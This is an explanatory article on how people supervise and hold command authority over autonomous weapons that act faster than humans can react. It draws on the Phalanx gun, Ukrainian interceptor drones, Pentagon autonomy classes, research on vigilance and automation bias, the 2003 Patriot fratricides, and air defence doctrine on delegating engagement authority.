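# Monitoring and command authority over autonomous robots that act faster than human supervisors

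## When does a robot act faster than its supervisor?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, chooses and acts in the physical world without a person approving each action. Armed forces have used such machines since about 1980, at first mainly to shoot down missiles, and police forces, border agencies and security services now use them too. An autonomous robot can complete an action before the person responsible for it has seen what it is doing, understood it and responded, in which case any control that depends on that person's reaction comes too late.

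The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for the close defence of ships, is a long-serving example. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, it was first installed on a ship, the USS Coral Sea, in 1980. The gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It fires at these targets at 4,500 rounds a minute, which would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds. Its radar tracks both the target and the outgoing shells so that the gun can correct its aim as it fires. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the gun's range as 300 metres to 5 kilometres, with low effectiveness inside 500 metres and beyond a few kilometres. At an illustrative speed of 600 metres a second, a missile would travel from 5 kilometres away to 500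 metres away in 7.5 seconds.

Nobody approves individual bursts in that time. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider that an operator can switch the gun to automatic fire when too many missiles are coming in. The operator still makes a decision, but makes it earlier, and it covers whatever the gun then engages.

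Interceptor drones, a newer case, are small, fast aircraft that find, catch and destroy other drones in flight. Ukraine uses them against the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. Centrum.cz's *Raketa za 30 milionů je minulost*, a Czech news article, gives the interceptors a speed of more than 350 kilometres an hour, against 150 to 180 for the older Shaheds with piston engines. Levytska (2026), in *Technology for autonomous interception of Shahed drones created in Ukraine*, reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a system in June 2026 that "automates 95% of the entire interception process". The operator still watches the targets move in real time, selects one and authorises the engagement, according to Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions*. Only then does the system guide the drone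 to the target and identify it without help. Another Ukrainian interceptor, the Octopus, needs no human approval for each intercept, according to an opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*; a program picks the target.

### Who selects the target, and who can still stop the robot

The supervisor is the person assigned to watch one or more robots and intervene when needed. Specialists describe the supervisor's position in relation to a decision "loop". A supervisor in the loop must approve each action. A supervisor on the loop can watch and override, but the robot does not wait for approval. Nobody can intervene after release if the supervisor is off the loop. American doctrine is moving toward on-the-loop supervision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting principles from April 2026 under which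 AI is expected to start actions while people monitor.

Command authority is the recognised right to order, limit, change or end what a robot does, and a named person or post holds it. Engagement authority is the part of command authority that permits force against a target. A sailor who switches a Phalanx to automatic fire exercises engagement authority in advance, and the sailor's position changes from in the loop to on the loop.

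The U.S. Department of Defense classifies weapons differently. The three classes in the table come from its directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs how the department develops and fields such weapons and uses the word "operator" for the person in charge.

| Pentagon class | Who selects the target | What a person can do after activation | Nearest loop term | Example |
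|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies with the weapon; sometimes nothing | In the loop | Interceptor drone sent at a Shahed that the operator chose |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Intervene and end engagements | On the loop | Ship's gun on automatic fire, with a supervisor at the switch |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Off the loop, if it has no override | Loitering munition that hunts without a radio link |

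Under the U.S. Department of Defense's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of these. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a general type of tank does not. Homing missiles that nobody can recall are also classed as semi-autonomous, provided that crews launch them so that the seeker will probably find only the chosen target. A supervisor may therefore have no way to stop a semi-autonomous weapon after launch. Terms such as "in the loop" fit such a missile badly because a person controls the launch but cannot intervene afterward.

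Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* identifies a gap in the idea of a target group. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether drones that now search for single tanks are still attacking something a person selected, so a delay can move a weapon from one class towards another without any change to the weapon itself.

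Whether a weapon acts autonomously depends as much on how it is used as on how it is built. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each engagement, which, as Just Security notes, makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous in practice. The use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone is disputed. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator performs its precision strikes throughout. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya with no data connection between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, which STM denies. The answer depends on the orders, the software settings and the state of the radio link at the time, so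 examining a Kargu-2's hardware could not settle the dispute.

### Speed, numbers and lost contact

A robot can act faster than its supervisor because a single action is very quick. The Phalanx is one example, and the defence of Ukrainian cities now provides others. Russia has added jet engines to its attack drones, which reach up to 600 kilometres an hour (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*). According to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, this has cut the time Ukraine's mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

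A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in a minute, and one flying at 600 covers that distance in 18 seconds, so speed alone does not explain a tenfold cut in time. If both figures are right, the remaining loss probably comes from crews noticing the drone later. One reason, according to Centrum.cz, is that the jet-powered drones fly at 4,000 to 7,000 metres instead of 100 to 500, so their sound reaches the ground late and from a misleading direction, and optical tracking at night is very hard at that distance. Better sensors could recover some of the time lost to late detection, but a quicker crew could not.

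The direction of approach also affects how much time a supervisor has. An interceptor flying at 350 kilometres an hour closes the last kilometre to a 180-kilometre-an-hour Shahed in about 21 seconds if it chases from behind, but in about 7 seconds if the two meet head-on. The same supervisor might have time to call off the chase but not the head-on attack.

A supervisor can fall behind even when each action is slow, if too many need approval at once. Ukrainian interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. Spread evenly over the month, that is one every 13 minutes, and one person could easily approve each intercept. But drones often arrive in clusters. In a hypothetical raid of 70 drones within ten minutes, a lone supervisor would have to approve an intercept every 8.6 seconds. Whether supervision works therefore depends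 on the peak rate rather than the average. The Cipher Brief argues from mass raids that requiring approval for every intercept can lead to more deaths than it prevents, a claim that remains in dispute.

A supervisor cannot control a robot after losing contact with it, even if it is a ground robot moving at walking pace. Russian jamming regularly cuts the radio link to Ukrainian attack drones, and Horowitz told Schneider that some of these drones now fly the last kilometre on their own, using a stored library of permitted targets. Just Security reports that the Russian V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to strike), can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. The description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

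### The time budget

The effect of a robot's action is its physical result, such as a strike, a collision or a blocked road. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a wrong action and that effect. A supervisor can prevent the effect only if four delays together fit inside the budget:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to send the command + time for the robot to stop < time to the effect*

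In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar detects a missile 12 kilometres away, approaching at 600 metres a second, which leaves 20 seconds before impact. The ship's gun turns towards a decoy instead. The supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice the error, 4 to decide what to do and 1 to send the command, and the gun takes 2 seconds to break off and turn to the real missile, so the correction takes 10 seconds in total. If the error shows as soon as the radar detects the missile, the correction is complete with 10 seconds to spare. If the gun turns to the decoy only when the missile is 5 kilometres away, 8.3 seconds remain and the correction comes too late, even though the supervisor is just as quick. The time available for correction starts at the first sign of the error, so a long detection range helps little when the error comes late.

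A gun that fires on a friendly aircraft leaves still less time. At the muzzle velocity of 1.1 kilometres a second that the National Academies give for the Phalanx, shells need about 1.8 seconds to reach an aircraft 2 kilometres away, or slightly more because they slow down in flight. By the time the first shell arrives, the gun has fired about 135, and no command can call them back. The supervisor can realistically intervene only while the gun is still turning. The last delay on the left of the formula must therefore account for everything the robot has already set in motion, such as shells in flight, a vehicle's momentum or a drone in its final dive.

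With a group of robots, or with one robot that acts repeatedly, the useful question is how much happens before a stop takes hold:

*actions taken before the stop works = action rate × total delay*

If 50 robots each make one consequential decision every 10 seconds, together they make 5 a second. If the supervisor's four delays add up to 4 seconds, 20 decisions go through before the robots stop. The group is too fast to supervise even though each robot alone is slow enough, since 4 seconds is well under 10. To limit this to one decision, the total delay would have to fall to a fifth of a second, or the group would have to shrink to two robots.

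The calculation assumes that a single command stops all 50 robots at once. If the supervisor must halt them one by one, at one a second after the first 4 seconds, they make about 140 decisions instead of 20 before the last one stops. The calculation also counts every decision, right or wrong. When one robot has a fault the others don't share, it makes on average 0.4 decisions in those 4 seconds, and the supervisor will often catch it in time. When all 50 run the same faulty software, all 20 decisions may be wrong. Identical robots are therefore harder to supervise than the same number of different ones, even when both groups make decisions at the same rate.

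These sums help determine which of the Pentagon's classes a weapon belongs to. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a weapon as operator-supervised only if its design lets operators end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which sets a time limit without giving a number. A switch that takes effect after 10 seconds does not meet that limit on a gun whose shells arrive in 2 seconds, however prominent the switch is. Judging whether a 4-second delay is short enough for the 50 robots requires first deciding whether 20 wrong actions would be acceptable. Engineers can measure the delay, but a commander has to decide before release how many wrong actions are acceptable.

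When there is too little time for a person to intervene, control has to come from a person before release or from a machine during the action. Four measures are available. Prior limits fix the permitted targets, area, duration and number of actions in advance, so a commander can spend minutes or days on decisions that nobody could make in seconds. A cap of five actions, for example, holds even if no stop command arrives. Automatic checks use a program that runs at the robot's speed to notice problems and decide how to respond. Stopping mechanisms reduce the time needed to send a stop command and halt the robot, and they include whatever the robot does by itself when it can no longer receive commands. Recording does not shorten any of the delays or prevent the first wrong action, but it may let people find the fault before the robot, or another with the same software, is used again. It has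 to be running before the robot's first effect, because nobody can later recover sensor data that the robot did not store.

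## How well do people supervise fast machines?

Two of the four delays in the time budget, noticing and deciding, depend on the supervisor. Psychologists have measured both since the 1940s, and armed forces have learned about them from accidents. There is plenty of evidence on people monitoring dials and automated cars, but very little on people monitoring armed robots.

### Attention, trust and taking back control

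Attention fades within the first half-hour of an uneventful watch. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, showed this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), part of his wartime work on radar operators. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step a second. Twelve times each half-hour it made a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. A working robot should act wrongly far less often than the pointer made double steps, so supervising it is probably harder.

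Air defence crews may wait for days before they have to act. In 2004 the general commanding the U.S. Army's air defence centre asked how crews could be alert at the right time, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot air defence missile since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) says it is unrealistic to expect anyone monitoring an automated system to stay vigilant for long periods.

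Even an alert supervisor can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested this on students doing a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and all had instruments that were always right. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it caught 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. These figures show that people are poor at catching an aid's mistakes, which is the supervisor's job, but they cover only the aid's failures and so don't show that people do worse with an aid overall.

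Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a task closer to the use of weapons. Participants judged from briefly shown images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot's opinion, and then decided whether to fire from a simulated drone. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their judgement in most of these cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Most did not notice that the robot had no information to offer. However, the images were deliberately hard to judge, and taking advice is reasonable when one is unsure.

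Evidence from real targeting is weaker. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli personnel in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, approved targets from a program called Lavender without having time to verify them. Nobody has published a controlled measure of how many wrong targets the reviewers caught. The article accepts that reviewers sometimes catch obvious errors but argues that they cannot check the reasoning behind each target at that pace.

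A supervisor who does notice a problem must still understand the situation before acting. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated road scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds and then tried to reconstruct the traffic. They placed the cars more accurately as viewing time increased up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when there was no emergency.

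That spread matters more to a designer than the average does. The hypothetical ship's supervisor noticed the gun's error and decided what to do within 7 seconds, which is plausible only for someone already following events. A robot that is safe only when its supervisor responds in 7 seconds is unsafe with many of the people who will supervise it, and with almost anyone at the end of an uneventful night.

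### How many robots can one person manage?

One person can direct about a hundred robots for a few hours if the robots do most of the work themselves. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) provides the best field evidence. It studied the last exercise of OFFSET, a swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021, at an Army training site built to resemble a town, a single "swarm commander" sent small drones and ground vehicles to find and secure a high-value target. Printed tags represented civilians, hostile fighters and bombs. On the main data-collection days, the commander had 81 to 93 physical robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

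The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the robots directly. The commander mostly started prepared mission plans and chose ready-made tactics, such as surveying a building, from a menu. Software then picked suitable robots, and the robots planned their own routes. Adams, interviewed in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, compared the tactics to a quarterback's plays and said that workload rose while the commander adjusted a play and fell once it was sent.

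Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. It classed 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. According to Adams, the overload lasted three to five minutes at a time, typically in stressful conditions such as high winds. The commanders told her they had never felt unable to continue.

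A few minutes of overload is very long compared with a robot's time budget, though it may not matter much in a three-hour shift. The 50 hypothetical robots that together make five decisions a second would make 900 in three minutes.

The result also comes from only two commanders, who had both worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The headset made it impossible to track their eyes, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of another task, although much of the job is visual. Other staff acted as safety spotters and changed batteries. Most importantly for supervision, the researchers measured how hard the commanders worked and whether they completed missions, but not how many wrong robot actions they noticed in time. A commander could miss several and still finish a mission comfortably. *From Warfighting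 Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how the programme's other team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

Adams credits the robots' ability to look after themselves. A drone with a low battery, for example, could call its own replacement and fly home. She told the interviewer that large groups become manageable when each robot needs a person less than once every ten minutes. If each of 100 robots needed attention once every ten minutes, the commander would face a new request every 6 seconds on average. The number of robots that one person can manage therefore depends mainly on how often each needs help, so a figure from one mission is a poor predictor for another.

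A large, sudden increase in the size of the group can make monitoring harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of simulated drone flocks. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to say which of four colours it was and rate their workload. Sixteen people saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips, and these changes had little effect on accuracy. The other 18 saw flocks of 8 to 24 with larger changes. Their accuracy fell when the flock grew by eight drones and rose when it shrank by eight.

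After a small decrease in the size of the flock, people also tended to report a higher workload than when it had been that size all along. A supervisor who takes over a colleague's robots should probably receive them a few at a time, though the workload in an air raid won't rise so gradually. The participants were members of the public watching short clips, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often flag a lost drone by itself. The experiment is better evidence about the limits of monitoring than about command.

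### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the crew on the loop.

Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. It changed that guidance after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode. The Army later cut crews' training and put less experienced people at the consoles.

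The Tornado was returning from a mission in March 2003 when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and they fired. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the inquiry. A security blog post, flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, gives the same figure.

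The crew had little to check the display against. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its transponder had lost power. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The ministry also criticised the system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered weapons from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was known to have. It concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. But waiting would have felt very dangerous to people who believed a missile was coming at them.

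After this, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system displayed a nonexistent ballistic missile, an error investigators later traced to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the false target, it switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18.

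Commanders had wanted standby to add a human decision before every launch. It did, but the person who made that decision did not know or did not remember that it would fire the missile. He could have checked the batteries' mode. An Army board also found that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He gives no decision time for the F/A-18 case but notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a crew to get permission from the Air Force. The Air Force nevertheless began to require its permission for every shot, which in effect removed Patriot from combat.

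In a 2005 report on Patriot, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked poorly, that air defence units did not share enough information, and that Patriot's displays, software and procedures relied too much on automation. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its crews engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With that many flights, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control.

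Hawley agrees that crews trusted the system too readily, but he is less hopeful about the remedy. He thinks a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, and after 35 years he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision. If he is right, giving operators more control would not have been enough, because they would have used it to approve what the display showed them.

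### The South African gun accident

On 12 October 2007 a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. It killed nine soldiers and injured more than a dozen. Nobody disputes the deaths, that the gun was a twin-barrelled Oerlikon GDF-005, or that it fired towards the soldiers' own positions.

The cause is less certain. Early press reports suggested a software fault, because a computer can aim the gun, but South Africa's defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure. If the ministry was right, the gun did not select a target and the accident had little to do with autonomy, although writers on autonomous weapons often cite it. Whatever the cause, the gun fired too quickly for anyone nearby to intervene, so the accident is weak evidence of how well people supervise. Physically limiting the directions in which the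 gun could fire would have helped more than a more attentive crew.

### Mistakes by people in full control

People also kill by mistake when they make the decision themselves. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could fire automatically, but the captain gave the order, about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Crew members had told him that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared their reports with the ship's recorded data, which showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how they read the data.

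Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake from August 2009, when he was leading a U.S. Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. The platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight. Ramos reports no deaths.

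The cause of a more recent incident is still uncertain. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* then relayed a Wall Street Journal report, which it could not confirm, that a Kuwaiti fighter jet had shot them down. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that the jet's pilot may have fired three missiles by mistake while responding to Iranian drones. If so, a person in direct control of the weapons made the same error three times.

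This evidence doesn't show whether people or machines make fatal mistakes more often, because no one has counted how many opportunities each had to make them. Investigators also study shots that hit the wrong target, but they usually have nothing to investigate when a supervisor correctly holds fire.

The cases are more useful for showing how the errors differ. The Patriot crew believed a display that was wrong, whereas the Vincennes crew misread correct data. A person and a machine could in principle catch each other's mistakes, and Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. He opposes letting software make the decision in close combat, where telling a fighter from a civilian depends on context, but he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

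Such a check works only if the person and the machine have different evidence. The Tornado's attackers had little information apart from the system's own display, so a second person at the same console would probably have agreed with the first. Ramos had several sources, but they were all wrong at the same time. Having a person approve a machine's decision, or adding a machine's assessment to a person's, does little good when both rely on the same faulty information.

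### Does supervision collapse under pressure?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a U.S. advocacy group, claimed in a 2026 policy paper that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions" and turns into rubber-stamping. The group blames automation bias, short decision times and the difference in speed between people and machines. The Patriot cases and the laboratory results support much of this.

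It is still too strong to say that human supervision collapses in general. The students who relied on a faulty aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, so they caught most of them. A supervisor that good is useful as one of several safeguards but would be dangerous as the only one. The OFFSET commanders kept working when overloaded and completed missions, but they faced no real enemy and nobody counted the errors they missed.

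The paper also states that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the British inquiry, which had reason to examine the timing closely, gave a minute. The difference affects what needs fixing. The crew's speed would be enough to explain the failure if they had only ten seconds. If they had a minute, it is more likely that they failed because their display was misleading and they had no independent way to check it, and a few more seconds would probably have changed little.

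Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defensive systems that cannot wait. Patriot would probably be exempt when it engages ballistic missiles. To support the five-second figure, the group cites the experiment by Lu and colleagues and argues that people understand very little in under 3 seconds and gain little after about 7. But the participants were still getting better at judging relative speed after 20 seconds, and much of what an air defence crew has to judge is how a radar track is moving. The group calls five seconds a bare minimum and says that operators also need training and better displays.

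The evidence suggests that even with enough time, supervision becomes a formality if the supervisor can judge the machine only by its own output. When supervisors have both time and independent evidence, supervision is unreliable but useful. More supervision is not always safer. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, because operators who distrust the system and insist on approving each engagement could be overwhelmed.

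### Which remedies work?

Training helps most when it includes the machine's failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced the adviser's errors in training later checked its recommendations more carefully, though still not completely. After 2003, the Army similarly added false tracks to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Similar incidents still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley reports that the total length of training had barely grown and that crews still moved on before they became proficient, so the Army has not really tested what thorough training could achieve.

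The evidence reasonably supports limiting supervisors' workload. Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests largely avoided the usual decline in detection, which supports rotating supervisors often. For groups of robots, the OFFSET results support reducing how often each robot needs help more than they support setting a fixed maximum number of robots. Workload also has to stay within the limit at the busiest moment.

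Better displays are probably worthwhile, but they are hard to test in isolation. Adams credits part of the OFFSET result to simple icons for each robot's condition and to hiding information that the commander did not need. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) warns that screens which explain an AI system's reasoning can add complexity and weaken human control. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, argues that when operators first comment on a system during final testing, it is too late to change a confusing interface. Adding a warning to Patriot that "ready" meant "fire" would have been a small change during development, and it might have saved the F/A-18.

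Experimental evidence also supports reducing false alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an aid prone to false alarms damaged people's performance more than one prone to misses, partly because people stopped responding to it. But an alarm that sounds less often will usually miss more real faults. With a weapon that acts in seconds, the supervisor may not have time to find a missed fault unaided, so setting the alarm's threshold is as much a decision about acceptable harm as about good design.

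## What can a commander decide before a robot is released?

Before releasing a robot, a commander can decide what it may attack, where, for how long, how many times and on what evidence. Air defence forces have worked this way for decades, because a crew facing a missile often has no time to ask permission. Their methods are a good model for robots, but they depend on a trained person to read the order and apply it sensibly.

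### How air defence delegates the decision to fire

Armed forces distinguish positive control from procedural control, terms that strictly describe ways of managing airspace. Positive control relies on identifying and tracking each aircraft electronically, while procedural control relies on orders and procedures agreed beforehand. In its 2022 manual on short-range air defence, the U.S. Army also applies the terms to the decision to fire. A higher headquarters authorises each engagement under positive control, while procedural control lets the unit decide for itself under standing rules.

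Under procedural control, a headquarters usually watches its units and steps in only when necessary, for example to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two units firing at the same target. If a unit loses all contact with headquarters, it carries on under the latest rules it received. The Army calls this "autonomous" operation, although the unit is a human crew.

A commander controls how freely crews may fire by declaring a weapons control status for a particular area and time. Under weapons hold, crews may fire only in self-defence or on a higher commander's order. Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, including aircraft they cannot identify. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the American forces' shared doctrine on air and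 missile threats, allows several statuses to apply at once. For example, a commander might declare weapons free around a government building while the surrounding area stays under weapons tight.

A stricter weapons control status does not make identification more accurate. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 believed they were firing at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, which is allowed even under weapons hold, the strictest status.

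Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who leads all the services in a theatre of war and normally delegates it to an area air defence commander. That officer can delegate it further, to regional and sector commanders, a battalion or a single fire unit. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the smallest short-range units decide whether to fire at drones and cruise missiles, and missile batteries decide about ballistic missiles. Sector commanders or their superiors normally keep the decision about enemy aircraft. It makes sense to refer that decision to a higher commander because aircraft usually leave more time than ballistic missiles do, and a mistake is more likely to kill a friendly crew.

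The doctrine also favours delegating no more than necessary. A headquarters that can manage the battle adequately should keep engagement authority, and an area commander who delegates it must specify the conditions and limits. A separate commit authority permits a unit to prepare, for instance by tracking a target or sending up a fighter, but not to fire. A commander can delegate commit authority and keep engagement authority, to keep a lower command from escalating a conflict by accident. The same division would suit robots, since a drone can follow a vehicle without permission to strike it.

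The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), its main manual on air and missile defence, allows commanders in an intense air battle to delegate engagement authority to the leader of an Avenger team, which operates a vehicle that carries short-range missiles. A commander who delegates this authority remains legally and ethically responsible for what the team does.

### Standing instructions on an Aegis ship

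Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, goes further by letting its crew put standing rules into the software. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated system covering everything "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, operators usually select a weapon and the system calculates when and where to fire.

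Crews can also enter "doctrine statements", rules that make the system act automatically when a target meets set conditions. The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires the manuals to cover how crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust the system's automatic reactions. A hypothetical statement would have the system fire two missiles if an object is within 20 kilometres, approaching below 100 metres at more than 250 metres a second, and not answering the query that identifies friendly aircraft.

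A program following such a rule would not have fired on Iran Air Flight 655 if it had used the ship's recorded data, which showed the airliner climbing well above that height. It would fire on a friendly fighter returning low and fast with a broken transponder. The program applies the rule more consistently than a frightened crew would, but it cannot recognise an exception that the rule's writers did not foresee. The captain has to look for such exceptions in advance and allow for them, perhaps by setting a corridor for returning aircraft in which the rule does not apply.

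A person remains in charge while the statements are active. In the captain's absence, the tactical action officer is responsible for the ship's weapons, according to the Navy training text *Detect to Engage Sequence*. The crew can switch a statement off, and a manual inhibit blocks firing even when the statements allow it. Using the inhibit saves time because no one has to work out which condition was wrong first. It still has to take effect within the time budget, and it cannot recall a shell that has already been fired.

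### Mission limits for a robot

A robot's mission limits combine a doctrine statement with a weapons control status. They must also set how much the robot may do and when its permission ends, because it may travel far from the person who released it.

The target type must be something that the robot's sensors can distinguish. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that people generally define a target profile, and the weapon searches for objects that match it. The weapon does this with sensors and computers much less capable than those of a headquarters. A commander could use the profile "a tracked vehicle with a gun turret", but not "an enemy vehicle" unless the robot has some way to tell whose vehicle it is.

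A commander can set the area and duration of a robot's operation, which limits where and for how long it can make a mistake. Air bases already use a similar limit. *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a U.S. Air Force advisory paper without the force of doctrine, gives an example in which a base commander receives authority to use the base's own air defences only inside a defined zone around the base. The zone extends no further than the base's short-range weapons can reach, and aircraft follow set procedures to enter and leave it.

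Rules of entry also help to identify intruders, because an aircraft that follows them probably belongs there. Breaking the rules is weaker evidence that an aircraft is an intruder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that identifying aircraft by whether they follow procedures is more prone to error than positive identification. A guard robot could misjudge people on foot in the same way, since someone who ignores a warning sign may be lost or unable to read it.

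A commander can cap the number of engagements to limit the damage if every other limit fails. The commander has to set this cap with the required confidence in mind, which is the score the robot's software must give a target before the robot may act. A high score can be misleading, because the proportion of targets identified correctly also depends on what else is in the area.

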